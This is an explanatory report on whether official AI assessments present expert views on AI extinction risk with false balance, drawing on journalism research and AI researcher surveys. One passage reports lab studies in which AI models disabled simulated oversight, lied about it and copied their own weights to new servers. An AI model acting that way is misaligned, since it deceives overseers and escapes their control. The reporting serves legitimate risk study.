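# False balance in scientific assessments of AI extinction risk

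## What is false balance, and how could an official report on AI commit it?

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or the expert support for them is clearly unequal. The term comes from the study of journalism, where coverage of climate change is the best-known case. The same problem can arise in the scientific reports on AI that governments commission, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction and the writers have to describe that disagreement somehow. They might do it in a sentence like this invented one:

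> Some experts expect advanced AI to cause human extinction, while others consider this implausible.

An official report might say that some experts expect AI to cause human extinction and others find this implausible. If a hundred experts hold firm opinions, that sentence is true whether 95, 50 or only five of them expect extinction and the rest find it implausible. A minister who reads it cannot tell how the experts are divided, who they are (people who build AI systems may think differently from economists or philosophers), or whether either group relies on experiments, forecasts or a chain of argument.

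The sentence also leaves out an expert who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty, because that person neither expects extinction nor finds it implausible. It gives no time frame either, and "implausible in the next ten years" is a much weaker claim than "implausible ever".

### False balance and fair reporting

False balance occurs only when support for competing views is clearly unequal and the writer presents them in a way that hides this, so even-handed wording is often correct. When experts divide about equally, or the evidence for each view is similarly strong, "experts disagree" is accurate, and picking a winner would mislead readers. When nobody has measured how opinion divides, writers can still report a disagreement if they add that the proportions are unknown.

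Balance in the ordinary, legitimate sense is about how a report treats evidence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines a "balanced" analysis as one that evaluates data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". That definition doesn't require equal room for every opinion, so a panel that followed it could write a very lopsided report if the evidence were lopsided.

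Support for a view can mean the number of experts who hold it or the quality of the evidence behind it, and these may differ. For example, a majority can hold an opinion out of habit while a minority has done the experiments. Evidence about human extinction is especially hard to compare because nobody has ever observed a case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Deciding which of two arguments based on such evidence is stronger takes considerable judgment. Counting experts instead gives a result that depends on which experts are counted.

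Writers can reduce the risk of false balance with a weight-of-evidence statement, which describes how much evidence or expert support each view has. Such statements can draw on expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting experts' judgments, usually as probabilities. The United Nations panel uses an expert elicitation in its discussion of the economy. It reports a median forecast for productivity growth in the United States (roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly), and adds that most of the disagreement remained even when the forecasters assumed the same pace of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb the technology. Readers learn both the median forecast and the main source of disagreement, which they would not learn from a statement that economists disagree.

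### The two international assessments

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for governments. Governments usually commission these reports jointly, hoping that a shared understanding of the facts will make it easier to act together. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists climate change, biodiversity and radiation among the fields where shared scientific understanding had to come before international progress. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of its 195 member states must approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full IPCC cycle typically takes five to seven years.

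AI has two international assessments, and neither works that way. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government recounts in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that 30 nations agreed there to develop an independent report on the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version followed in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 people write the report, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, but governments do not approve the text. The writing team has full discretion over the content, and the chair bears ultimate responsibility.

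The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms. Its task, as quoted by Arab News in *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise existing research. It does not cover military uses of AI. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, another annual report will be ready in time for a second meeting in May 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

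The UN panel's mandate is to document "consensus and disagreements", so its job includes describing splits among experts. An assessment can do this through recorded dissent, which means stating a disagreement in its text, in a note or in a minority statement. For example, the Irish representative on the advisory panel for the interim Safety Report of 2024 published a brief dissent, quoted by Pouget and colleagues, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative".

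The idea of false balance comes from newspapers, where a reporter who quotes one scientist from each side may have only an afternoon to find them. The Safety Report's writers had most of a year and guidance from over 100 experts, so they have less excuse for leaving out how many experts hold each view, but only if someone has counted.

### Extinction risk and loss of control

Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Surveys often combine it with permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them.

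Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they describe three conditions that would together produce such a case. An AI system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors or carrying out long plans by itself. It would also need a tendency to use them that way. Finally, people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or a power grid.

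Loss of control could end in extinction, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control would not always bring extinction or catastrophe. The possible outcomes include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. Extinction could also, in principle, happen without any loss of control. Someone who used AI to design a lethal pathogen might keep full control of the AI system throughout, and Bengio and colleagues accordingly discuss biological weapons under malicious use.

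The two also differ in what researchers can test. In laboratory experiments, AI models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time still fell well short of what a real loss of control would require. The experiments are still evidence about behaviors that could contribute to loss of control, while no comparable experiment exists for extinction.

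A cautious panel can therefore write at length about loss of control without addressing extinction. The executive summary of the United Nations panel's report warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and of a lack of reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems, but doesn't use the word extinction. Experts who agree that loss of control is possible may still disagree about whether it would kill everyone, so a report's statements about loss of control are weak evidence of whether its treatment of extinction is falsely balanced.

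In this report, the high-risk view is that extinction through AI is likely enough to demand urgent action. Its opponents call it alarmist. The low-risk view is that the possibility is negligible, or too speculative to guide policy. Its opponents call it dismissive. Neither view corresponds to a fixed probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity and argues that an improbable event can be just as worrying if it is severe enough. Two researchers might both put the chance of extinction at 2%, yet one might conclude that governments must act at once and the other that the estimate is too poorly supported to act on. A survey that collects only probabilities will therefore not show how many experts hold each view.

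### What a critic would have to show

The complaint that an official report commits false balance about extinction combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The report presents unequal views as equal. Showing this takes a close reading of the text and, separately, a measure of how much support each view has. The wording cannot settle it alone, since the invented sentence above would be fair if opinion divided evenly and unfair if it ran 95 to five.
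2. Readers take the views as equal. This is a claim about people, and the natural way to check it is to test them. An official who knows the field may read "some experts" as "a handful". Another may come away with the impression of an even split from a text that gave the proportions.
3. Governments then treat the split as an official finding. The evidence here would be laws, speeches, negotiating positions or court rulings that cite the report for the existence of a disagreement. A view that governments or courts can cite from an official report has gained official standing, meaning the authority that comes from appearing there.

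Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a badly worded sentence might not mislead anyone, and a government might cite a split that the report described accurately.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as varying greatly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) then quoted that passage to support its own statement that experts lack consensus on the question. This shows that one assessment's account of expert disagreement can be repeated in other documents, but it may prove little more. The Singapore document was a research agenda, not a law or a court ruling, its quotation kept the original's qualifications, and the passage concerned loss of control, not extinction. The case also doesn't show whether the original description was unfair.

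Either side can make the charge of false balance. The invented sentence gives too much weight to a dismissive minority if most experts hold the high-risk view, or to an alarmist minority if most hold the low-risk view. Both complaints might have some merit at once, because the majority can change with the question. Most experts could believe that extinction is possible enough to study while only a few believe that it is probable. A critic therefore has to specify which proposition the experts supposedly disagree about.

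People who think the risk is low have an obvious reason to be suspicious of both assessments, since Bengio leads or co-leads them and has argued in his own papers that the danger is grave. That is a reason to read the texts carefully, but it is not evidence of what they contain. The 2026 Safety Report also includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair.

Assessments can also make the opposite error, false consensus, by omitting or softening disputed findings so that experts appear to agree more than they do. A writer who leaves out a small minority's view to avoid false balance may create false consensus, particularly if the minority had good evidence. Political negotiation can also produce it. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. They expect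 the danger to be greatest where uncertainty is greatest. Their example is assigning likelihoods to future scenarios, which closely resembles the task of assessing extinction risk. The UN panel is independent of governments, but its 40 members still had to settle on a common text. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not identify which points members did not endorse.

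## What did research on news coverage find?

Researchers have studied false balance mostly in news coverage of climate change and vaccines. To measure how often stories present unequally supported views as equal, they use content analysis, which means sorting a large sample of articles into categories under fixed rules. To test whether such stories mislead readers, they run experiments in which randomly assigned groups see different versions of the same material.

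### How often newspapers balanced climate science

The best-known content analysis covers the United States. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times) for stories from 1988 to 2002 that contained the phrase "global warming". They left out editorials, opinion columns and letters, which gave them 3,543 news stories, and took every sixth one in date order for a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. The two researchers sorted them like this:

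| How the story treated the human contribution to warming | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the view that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubts about a human contribution | 6.18% |

A 1992 Los Angeles Times story is an example of a balanced account. It reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide was leading to potentially dangerous overheating, and then that skeptics saw no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. It did not indicate how many scientists held each view.

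By "bias", Boykoff and Boykoff meant a gap between the coverage and the scientific consensus, whatever the reporter's politics. They relied mainly on IPCC reports for an independent account of that consensus. The gap opened in 1990. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 had emphasised the human contribution, but then the subject became politically contested and a small group of skeptical spokespeople began to appear regularly in the news. Newspapers began giving doubters equal room in the same year that the IPCC published its first assessment of the science.

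Using one benchmark for the whole period may exaggerate the problem in the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff describe the IPCC as speaking "with increasing confidence", and the IPCC report they cite for a "discernible" human effect dates from 1996. A balanced story from 1991 was probably closer to the science of its day than the same story would have been in 2002.

They also coded how 367 stories covered action on global warming, and found that 78.20% were balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists generally agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem but objects that the analysis confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is fair, because climate scientists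 can establish that humans are warming the planet, but whether a government should respond with mandatory limits also depends on costs and values, about which they have no special authority. The 53% figure is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78% figure.

A study of AI reports could easily make the same mistake, because the high-risk view combines an estimate of the likelihood of extinction with a demand for urgent action. Anyone coding such a report would have to separate disagreement about the likelihood from disagreement about what governments should do.

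Researchers still cite the 2004 paper as though it described current coverage. Maxwell Boykoff, who co-wrote it, later joined a team that checked whether it does. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently and agreed about 90% of the time. Of the 2,662 articles that took a discernible position on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) conveyed the scientific consensus, 150 (about 6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (about 4%) denied or minimised the human role.

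Two of the newspapers from the earlier study also appear in the later one, which allows a rough comparison. In the later study, 6.9% of the relevant New York Times articles and 3.9% of those in the Washington Post were falsely balanced. McAllister and colleagues call their coding scheme consistent with the earlier one, but the categories are not identical. They coded articles by how large a human contribution each conveyed, so an article about an emissions bill that merely assumed humans cause warming could count as accurate. Their sample also includes letters and editorials. These differences might explain some of the fall from about half to a few per cent, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

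Accuracy averaged 90% but varied by year and newspaper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, soon after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, at 96%. Canada's National Post was accurate in 71% of its articles and the Toronto Star in 97%. In the National Post, outright denial (20%) was about twice as common as false balance (9%), and Britain's Daily Mail had nearly the same proportions. Both papers are conservative, and their editorial politics are a likelier cause of this pattern than reporters trying too hard to be fair. Eric Merkley, a political scientist who studied news coverage of expert consensus, similarly found partisan differences between outlets in how often false balance appeared. He also found that Democratic-leaning outlets were more likely to emphasise the expert view where Republican elites resisted it, and that the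 reverse was true where Democratic elites resisted it.

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared coverage of 386 prominent contrarians, including academics, politicians and business people, with coverage of the 386 most highly cited climate scientists in about 100,000 online and print articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists (26,072 against 17,530).

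Most of the excess in this figure, which is often cited as proof of false balance, came from blogs and minor news sites. In 30 mainstream outlets, the two groups appeared in almost the same number of articles (2,482 and 2,463). When Petersen and colleagues compared only contrarians who had published research on climate change with an equal number of top scientists, the scientists received 38% more coverage in those outlets. That lead is still small compared with the difference in their scientific records, since the scientists' work had received more than seven times as many citations.

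The method can't show how journalists treated the people they mentioned. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling explained in their *Addendum* (2020) that visibility means only that an article mentions a person's name, so an article rebutting a contrarian's argument counts the same as one endorsing it. They also selected the scientists by their citations, but took the contrarians from lists of conference speakers, report authors and people profiled by a campaigning website. Many people on such lists seek publicity, and some are politicians whom newspapers would mention anyway. Petersen and colleagues concede that this selection would make it circular to present the contrarians' greater visibility as a finding in itself.

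### Why journalists balance

Journalists have a professional norm of objectivity, which they usually follow by presenting both sides. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the media scholar Robert Entman, who defines balance as giving the legitimate spokespeople of conflicting sides "roughly equal attention". This works reasonably well for a dispute between political parties, where no body of evidence settles who is right and unequal treatment would look like favouritism. When reporters do the same with a scientific question, they imply that the two positions have similar scientific support.

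Balance also saves work. A typical reporter, even one who specialises in science, has neither the time nor the training to judge whether a claim about ice cores is correct. Quoting someone who disagrees takes a phone call and protects the reporter from the charge of accepting one side's story uncritically. Earlier media researchers cited by Boykoff and Boykoff therefore described balance as a substitute for checking whether claims are valid.

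Conflict is also newsworthy in itself. The American government's refusal to accept mandatory emissions cuts, which most developed countries wanted, was a dramatic story with two obvious sides, and reporters covered it that way. Broadcasters have an even stronger reason to look for opponents. Producers often design television and radio discussions to highlight or provoke disagreement, according to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020).

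People with an interest in the outcome can exploit false balance. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's Washington offices. They proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media work. One of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, so an article that gave both sides would count as a success.

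### What happens to readers

Only experiments can show whether falsely balanced articles mislead people, and the psychologist Derek Koehler ran the most demanding ones. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he told every participant exactly how many experts held each view, then tested whether a quotation from each side would still distort their impression of expert opinion.

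His first three studies used reviews by film critics. American participants recruited online saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received. Five of the films had mostly good reviews and five had divided the critics. A control group saw only the counts. The "balance" group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labeled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100.

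The balance group separated the two kinds of film less sharply in all three studies (with 195, 300 and 301 participants before exclusions). The differences between the groups were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was small in raw scores. In the first study, the control group rated the good films about 35 points above the mediocre ones, and the balance group rated them about 34 points above. The effect was largest in the third study, where Koehler had participants rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read it. He suggests that balance might matter more in ordinary reading, because quotations tend to attract more attention than background statistics.

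The third study also asked participants how much critics agreed overall across the films. The balance group perceived much less agreement than the control group, and this gap was far larger than the differences in the scores. Some of this gap may be an artefact. Participants who had just read ten pairs of clashing reviews could reasonably agree that reviews "often disagreed with one another" if they thought the question was about the excerpts.

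The fourth study is closer to the problem of an official report. Koehler took four statements that a standing panel of leading American economists had voted on, two with strong agreement and two without:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
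| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of 393 participants saw one statement with its percentages. Some also saw a short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. All participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how 20 other economists would vote.

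On the two statements with strong agreement, participants who had read the comments perceived clearly less agreement than those who had seen only the percentages. On the other two statements, the comments made little difference. This interaction was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it accounted for 2.8% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of .028). There was no detectable interaction on the question about 20 further economists.

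Koehler also asked whether the experts agreed enough for the government to base policy on their opinion. Participants who read the comments again distinguished less between the high-agreement and low-agreement statements (partial eta squared .019). Even when participants could see that 93% of economists favoured one answer and 2% the other, they were less inclined to treat the question as settled enough for policy after reading two short comments, one of them from the 2%.

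Koehler considers several explanations. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone chose it for its dissent. Two opposing comments may lead them to picture two camps, which moves their estimates towards an even split. Disagreement may also create a general feeling of uncertainty. Any uninformative text might dilute the effect of the numbers, but he thinks this less likely because two "typical" reviews did not reduce discrimination the way clashing ones did. The evidence on that point is thin, as the group who read typical reviews did not differ reliably from the balance group either.

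Other experiments gave participants no tally and used something closer to an ordinary newspaper article. In studies that Koehler summarises, Dixon and Clarke (2013) and later collaborators wrote versions of an article about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read a balanced version perceived more disagreement and less certainty among experts than people who read only the mainstream view or a control article.

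*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports a climate change experiment with 714 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population. One group read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. On average, these readers estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, compared with 68.9% in a control group that hadn't read the article. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = .046). The article had no significant effect on anything else measured, including acceptance of climate change, trust in climate scientists and support for climate policy. Both groups' estimates were far below the true figure of about 97%, so most of the underestimate must have had other causes.

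Some experiments produced mixed or null results. According to Koehler's summary, Corbett and Durfee (2004) found that adding a comment from a disagreeing expert to a newspaper article did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers. Mentioning other studies with opposite results did have an effect. Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of articles that either agreed or conflicted. The conflicting pairs increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another. Koehler called the evidence before his own work "somewhat slim".

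In experiments, quoting both sides can lower people's estimates of expert agreement, particularly when agreement is high, but the effect is usually small and does not always appear. Researchers have less evidence that a single balanced text changes what people believe about the subject itself or what they want governments to do.

### Do weight-of-evidence statements help?

Media scholars have long recommended that journalists keep quoting dissenters but also report what most of the evidence supports and what most experts think. Some broadcasters have adopted the idea. In 2014 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, concluded that programmes should try to establish the weight of scientific agreement and make it clear to audiences. The ethics handbook of the American network NPR contains a similar rule.

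Most of the experiments suggest that telling readers about the expert consensus helps. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view reduced people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such reduction, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, a Northwestern University article about the research, quotes the researchers' view that such statements can stop settled ideas from looking controversial while "allowing for fringe voices to be heard".

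Cook and colleagues told some participants about the 97% consensus before showing them the falsely balanced article. Those participants' average estimate of expert agreement was 86.1%, compared with 68.9% in the control group. Another group first read a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Their average estimate was 70.0%, roughly what it would have been without the misleading article. Participants who read both messages gave an average estimate of 83.9%, so adding the warning to the consensus statement did not raise the estimate.

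These results are compatible with Koehler's finding that quotations distort people's impressions even when they have the exact numbers, because the studies made different comparisons. Everyone in Koehler's experiments had the numbers, so he measured how much the quotations weakened the effect of the numbers. Cook and colleagues compared people who had been told the figure with people who hadn't, most of whom didn't know how high it was. Stating the consensus can therefore raise estimates a great deal while quotations lower them a little. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the 97% figure without the balanced article, so it is unclear whether the article caused any of the 11-point gap between 86 and 97.

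How the split in expert opinion is described seems to matter. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies* (2016) reports that describing how experts line up on a disputed claim can reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. But Koehler cites research by Kortenkamp and Basten (2015) in which vaguely describing one expert as part of a small minority did not fully undo the effect. He also cites a study in which a numerical statement about vaccines worked better alongside a photograph of a scientist or group of scientists who represented the majority.

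Schmid and colleagues tested whether the makeup of a debate panel could convey the weight of evidence. In three laboratory experiments with 887 participants in total, they showed mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three defenders of the science against three deniers or five defenders against one denier. They had registered in advance their prediction that the lopsided panel would do less damage to viewers' attitudes. They found no evidence that it did, even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke. A short warning about false balance before the debate did help.

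This null result has limits. The first experiment had only 101 participants, all psychology students, and the sample was planned to detect an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers also measured attitudes to vaccination and the intention to get vaccinated, but didn't test whether viewers had correctly inferred how expert opinion divides. Still, if five guests against one don't convey the balance of expert opinion to viewers, an official panel probably shouldn't expect readers to infer it from the number of citations or paragraphs on each side.

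### From newspapers to official reports

None of these experiments concerned AI or tested government officials reading a scientific assessment. Koehler paid his participants 25 cents for a film study that took about five minutes. Officials may have advisers, and they can look up a source or ask an author what "some experts" means. They may also have departmental positions to defend, and a sentence recording disagreement could be useful to them whether or not it misled them. Koehler thinks the effect could be weaker or stronger on unfamiliar and complex subjects, because readers might focus more on credentials and discount a small minority, or they might take any sign of conflict as proof that experts are undecided. He also leaves open how the effect changes for people who already hold strong opinions.

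Assessments also differ from news stories in format, since they rarely quote individual experts and instead summarise and cite groups of studies. This is closer to the version of Corbett and Durfee's article that did change readers' impressions, which mentioned studies with opposite results, than to the version with a dissenting comment. It is therefore risky to assume that a report avoids false balance because it has no opposing quotations. However, this evidence comes from only one experiment, and its readers saw a newspaper article.

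In Koehler's fourth study, on the question about government policy, readers were more willing to rely on the experts when the agreeing comment came first (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when it came second (2.87). Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference. The effect of comment order could matter to anyone drafting a summary, but Koehler had not predicted it and the other tests for order effects showed none, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

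Journalists' reasons for balancing opposing views apply only partly to scientific assessments. An assessment panel has time to judge claims and doesn't need to make conflict entertaining. Like journalists, though, it wants to appear impartial, and it may have a motive they lack, since a divided panel can more easily agree on a sentence that records both views.

The benchmark is the hardest part of this research to apply to AI. Boykoff and Boykoff could call a balanced story biased because the IPCC had already described the state of the science. For AI, the international assessments are the texts being examined for false balance, so using them as the standard would mean checking a report against itself. A critic would need another measure of expert opinion, such as a survey, but a survey about a future event is a weaker standard than decades of temperature records and published research. The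 reader experiments also depended on a benchmark. Cook and colleagues could say that an estimate of 63.5% was too low only because they knew the right answer was about 97%.

The remedies also carry a risk when the right answer isn't known. A weight-of-evidence statement moves readers towards whatever figure it contains, so a figure from an unrepresentative survey would mislead them more than "experts disagree" would. In Koehler's fourth study, opposing comments had little effect on readers' impressions when the economists really were divided, as they were over the minimum wage. If AI experts are similarly divided about extinction, an even-handed sentence may do little harm.

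## What do AI experts believe about extinction?

The longest-running survey of AI researchers' views on extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts has run four rounds since 2016. It conducted the newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. Across all three versions of the question (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes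 the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so roughly a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less.

Most respondents don't fit the example sentence, in which some experts expect extinction and others find it implausible. Fewer than 26% think the outcome is more likely than not, because the 26% with the highest estimates include everyone who answered 25%, 30% or 40%. "Implausible" might describe the view of the quarter who answered 1% or less. About half of the respondents are in between.

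The survey question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who answered 10% could put the chance of extinction alone anywhere from 0% to 10%.

AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Since about half gave a probability of 10% or more, a fair number of them must have preferred the current pace or a faster one. Support for more AI safety research was much broader, at 72%.

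Opinion may have moved since December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Its question differs from the earlier one about optimism, so the rise from 34% doesn't show a trend.

### Which side is the minority?

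An invented panel of 100 experts shows why it is hard to say which view most experts hold. Suppose they estimate the probability of extinction as follows:

| Estimate | Number of experts | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 30 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 15 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.00 |

The median is 5%, because the 50th and 51st answers, in order of size, are both 5%. The mean is about 8.3%, and about 60% of it comes from the ten most worried experts. If those ten had answered 20% instead of 50%, the mean would be about 5.3% and the median would still be 5%. A report could truthfully give either the median or the mean as the panel's average view.

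If an expert counts as worried at 10% or above, 25 of the 100 are worried, and a critic could complain that an even-handed sentence inflates a small alarmist group. If the threshold is 1%, 80 are worried, and another critic could complain that the same sentence inflates a small dismissive group. Both critics would have counted correctly. Small changes in wording also matter, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" would cut the worried group from 25 to 10.

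In the real survey, the share of respondents who count as worried also depends on the threshold: roughly three quarters at 1%, about half at 10% and about a quarter at 25%. The choice of threshold depends partly on how much risk a government ought to accept, which cannot be determined by counting experts.

### What earlier surveys found

The first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and used a different question. Respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%. This isn't a measure of extinction risk either, because an outcome could be extremely bad without causing extinction.

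The third round, in 2023, is the round that made headlines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked them about the chance of extinction or disempowerment in three ways: in general, as a result of humans being unable to control AI, and within the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Among the 1,321 people who answered the general version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

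The median for that question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two points. Round numbers probably explain much of the difference. When many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The two rounds also had different respondents, which could explain some of the change.

The middle 90% of AI experts' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%, Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers were much closer together than the experts', but he warns that these "are not independent judgments" and probably echo published surveys and other training data.

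Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical of press coverage of the 2023 survey results. The headline presented the median of widely scattered guesses as a joint statement by the researchers, and it left out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. The article does quote the survey team's warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

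Many optimists and pessimists in the 2023 survey also took the opposite outcome seriously. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### Would the people who didn't reply have agreed?

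For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that they did in the 2023 round, in which 15% responded. The reader argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks and so may have ignored the invitation, and that their estimates would have been lower. The reader also acknowledged that the survey team had taken steps to reduce this bias.

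Most of the invited researchers did not respond, and the overall share could be quite different if their views differ from those of respondents. About 760 researchers gave at least 10% in the newest survey, which is less than 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. Those who gave lower answers are also less than 4%. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 27% instead of 51%. That would still be thousands of published researchers, but a critic could no longer say that they were half of the field.

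The bias could also run the other way. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks it probably undercounted researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it found its sample. Some safety researchers at those companies have publicly given high estimates, though these are weak evidence of what the thousands of engineers who work alongside them believe.

Critics have objected to the questions as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers complaints about how the 2023 survey framed the future, and about its organisers' ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction risk as a priority. Those ties may have affected which questions the organisers asked, though they could not have directly changed anyone's answers. A more basic objection is that asking AI researchers for a probability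 assumes they have special knowledge of the distant future, although building a language model gives them little practice at forecasting what society will do with it.

Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* before the newest results came out. In it, she answers that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. She accepts some of the blame, because the 2022 results (from 738 respondents) appeared in a blog post that explained too little. Her defence is strongest on the sampling, since writing to everyone who published at certain venues is far better than asking volunteers. Good sampling can't turn guesses about an unprecedented event into measurements, and her team does not claim that it does.

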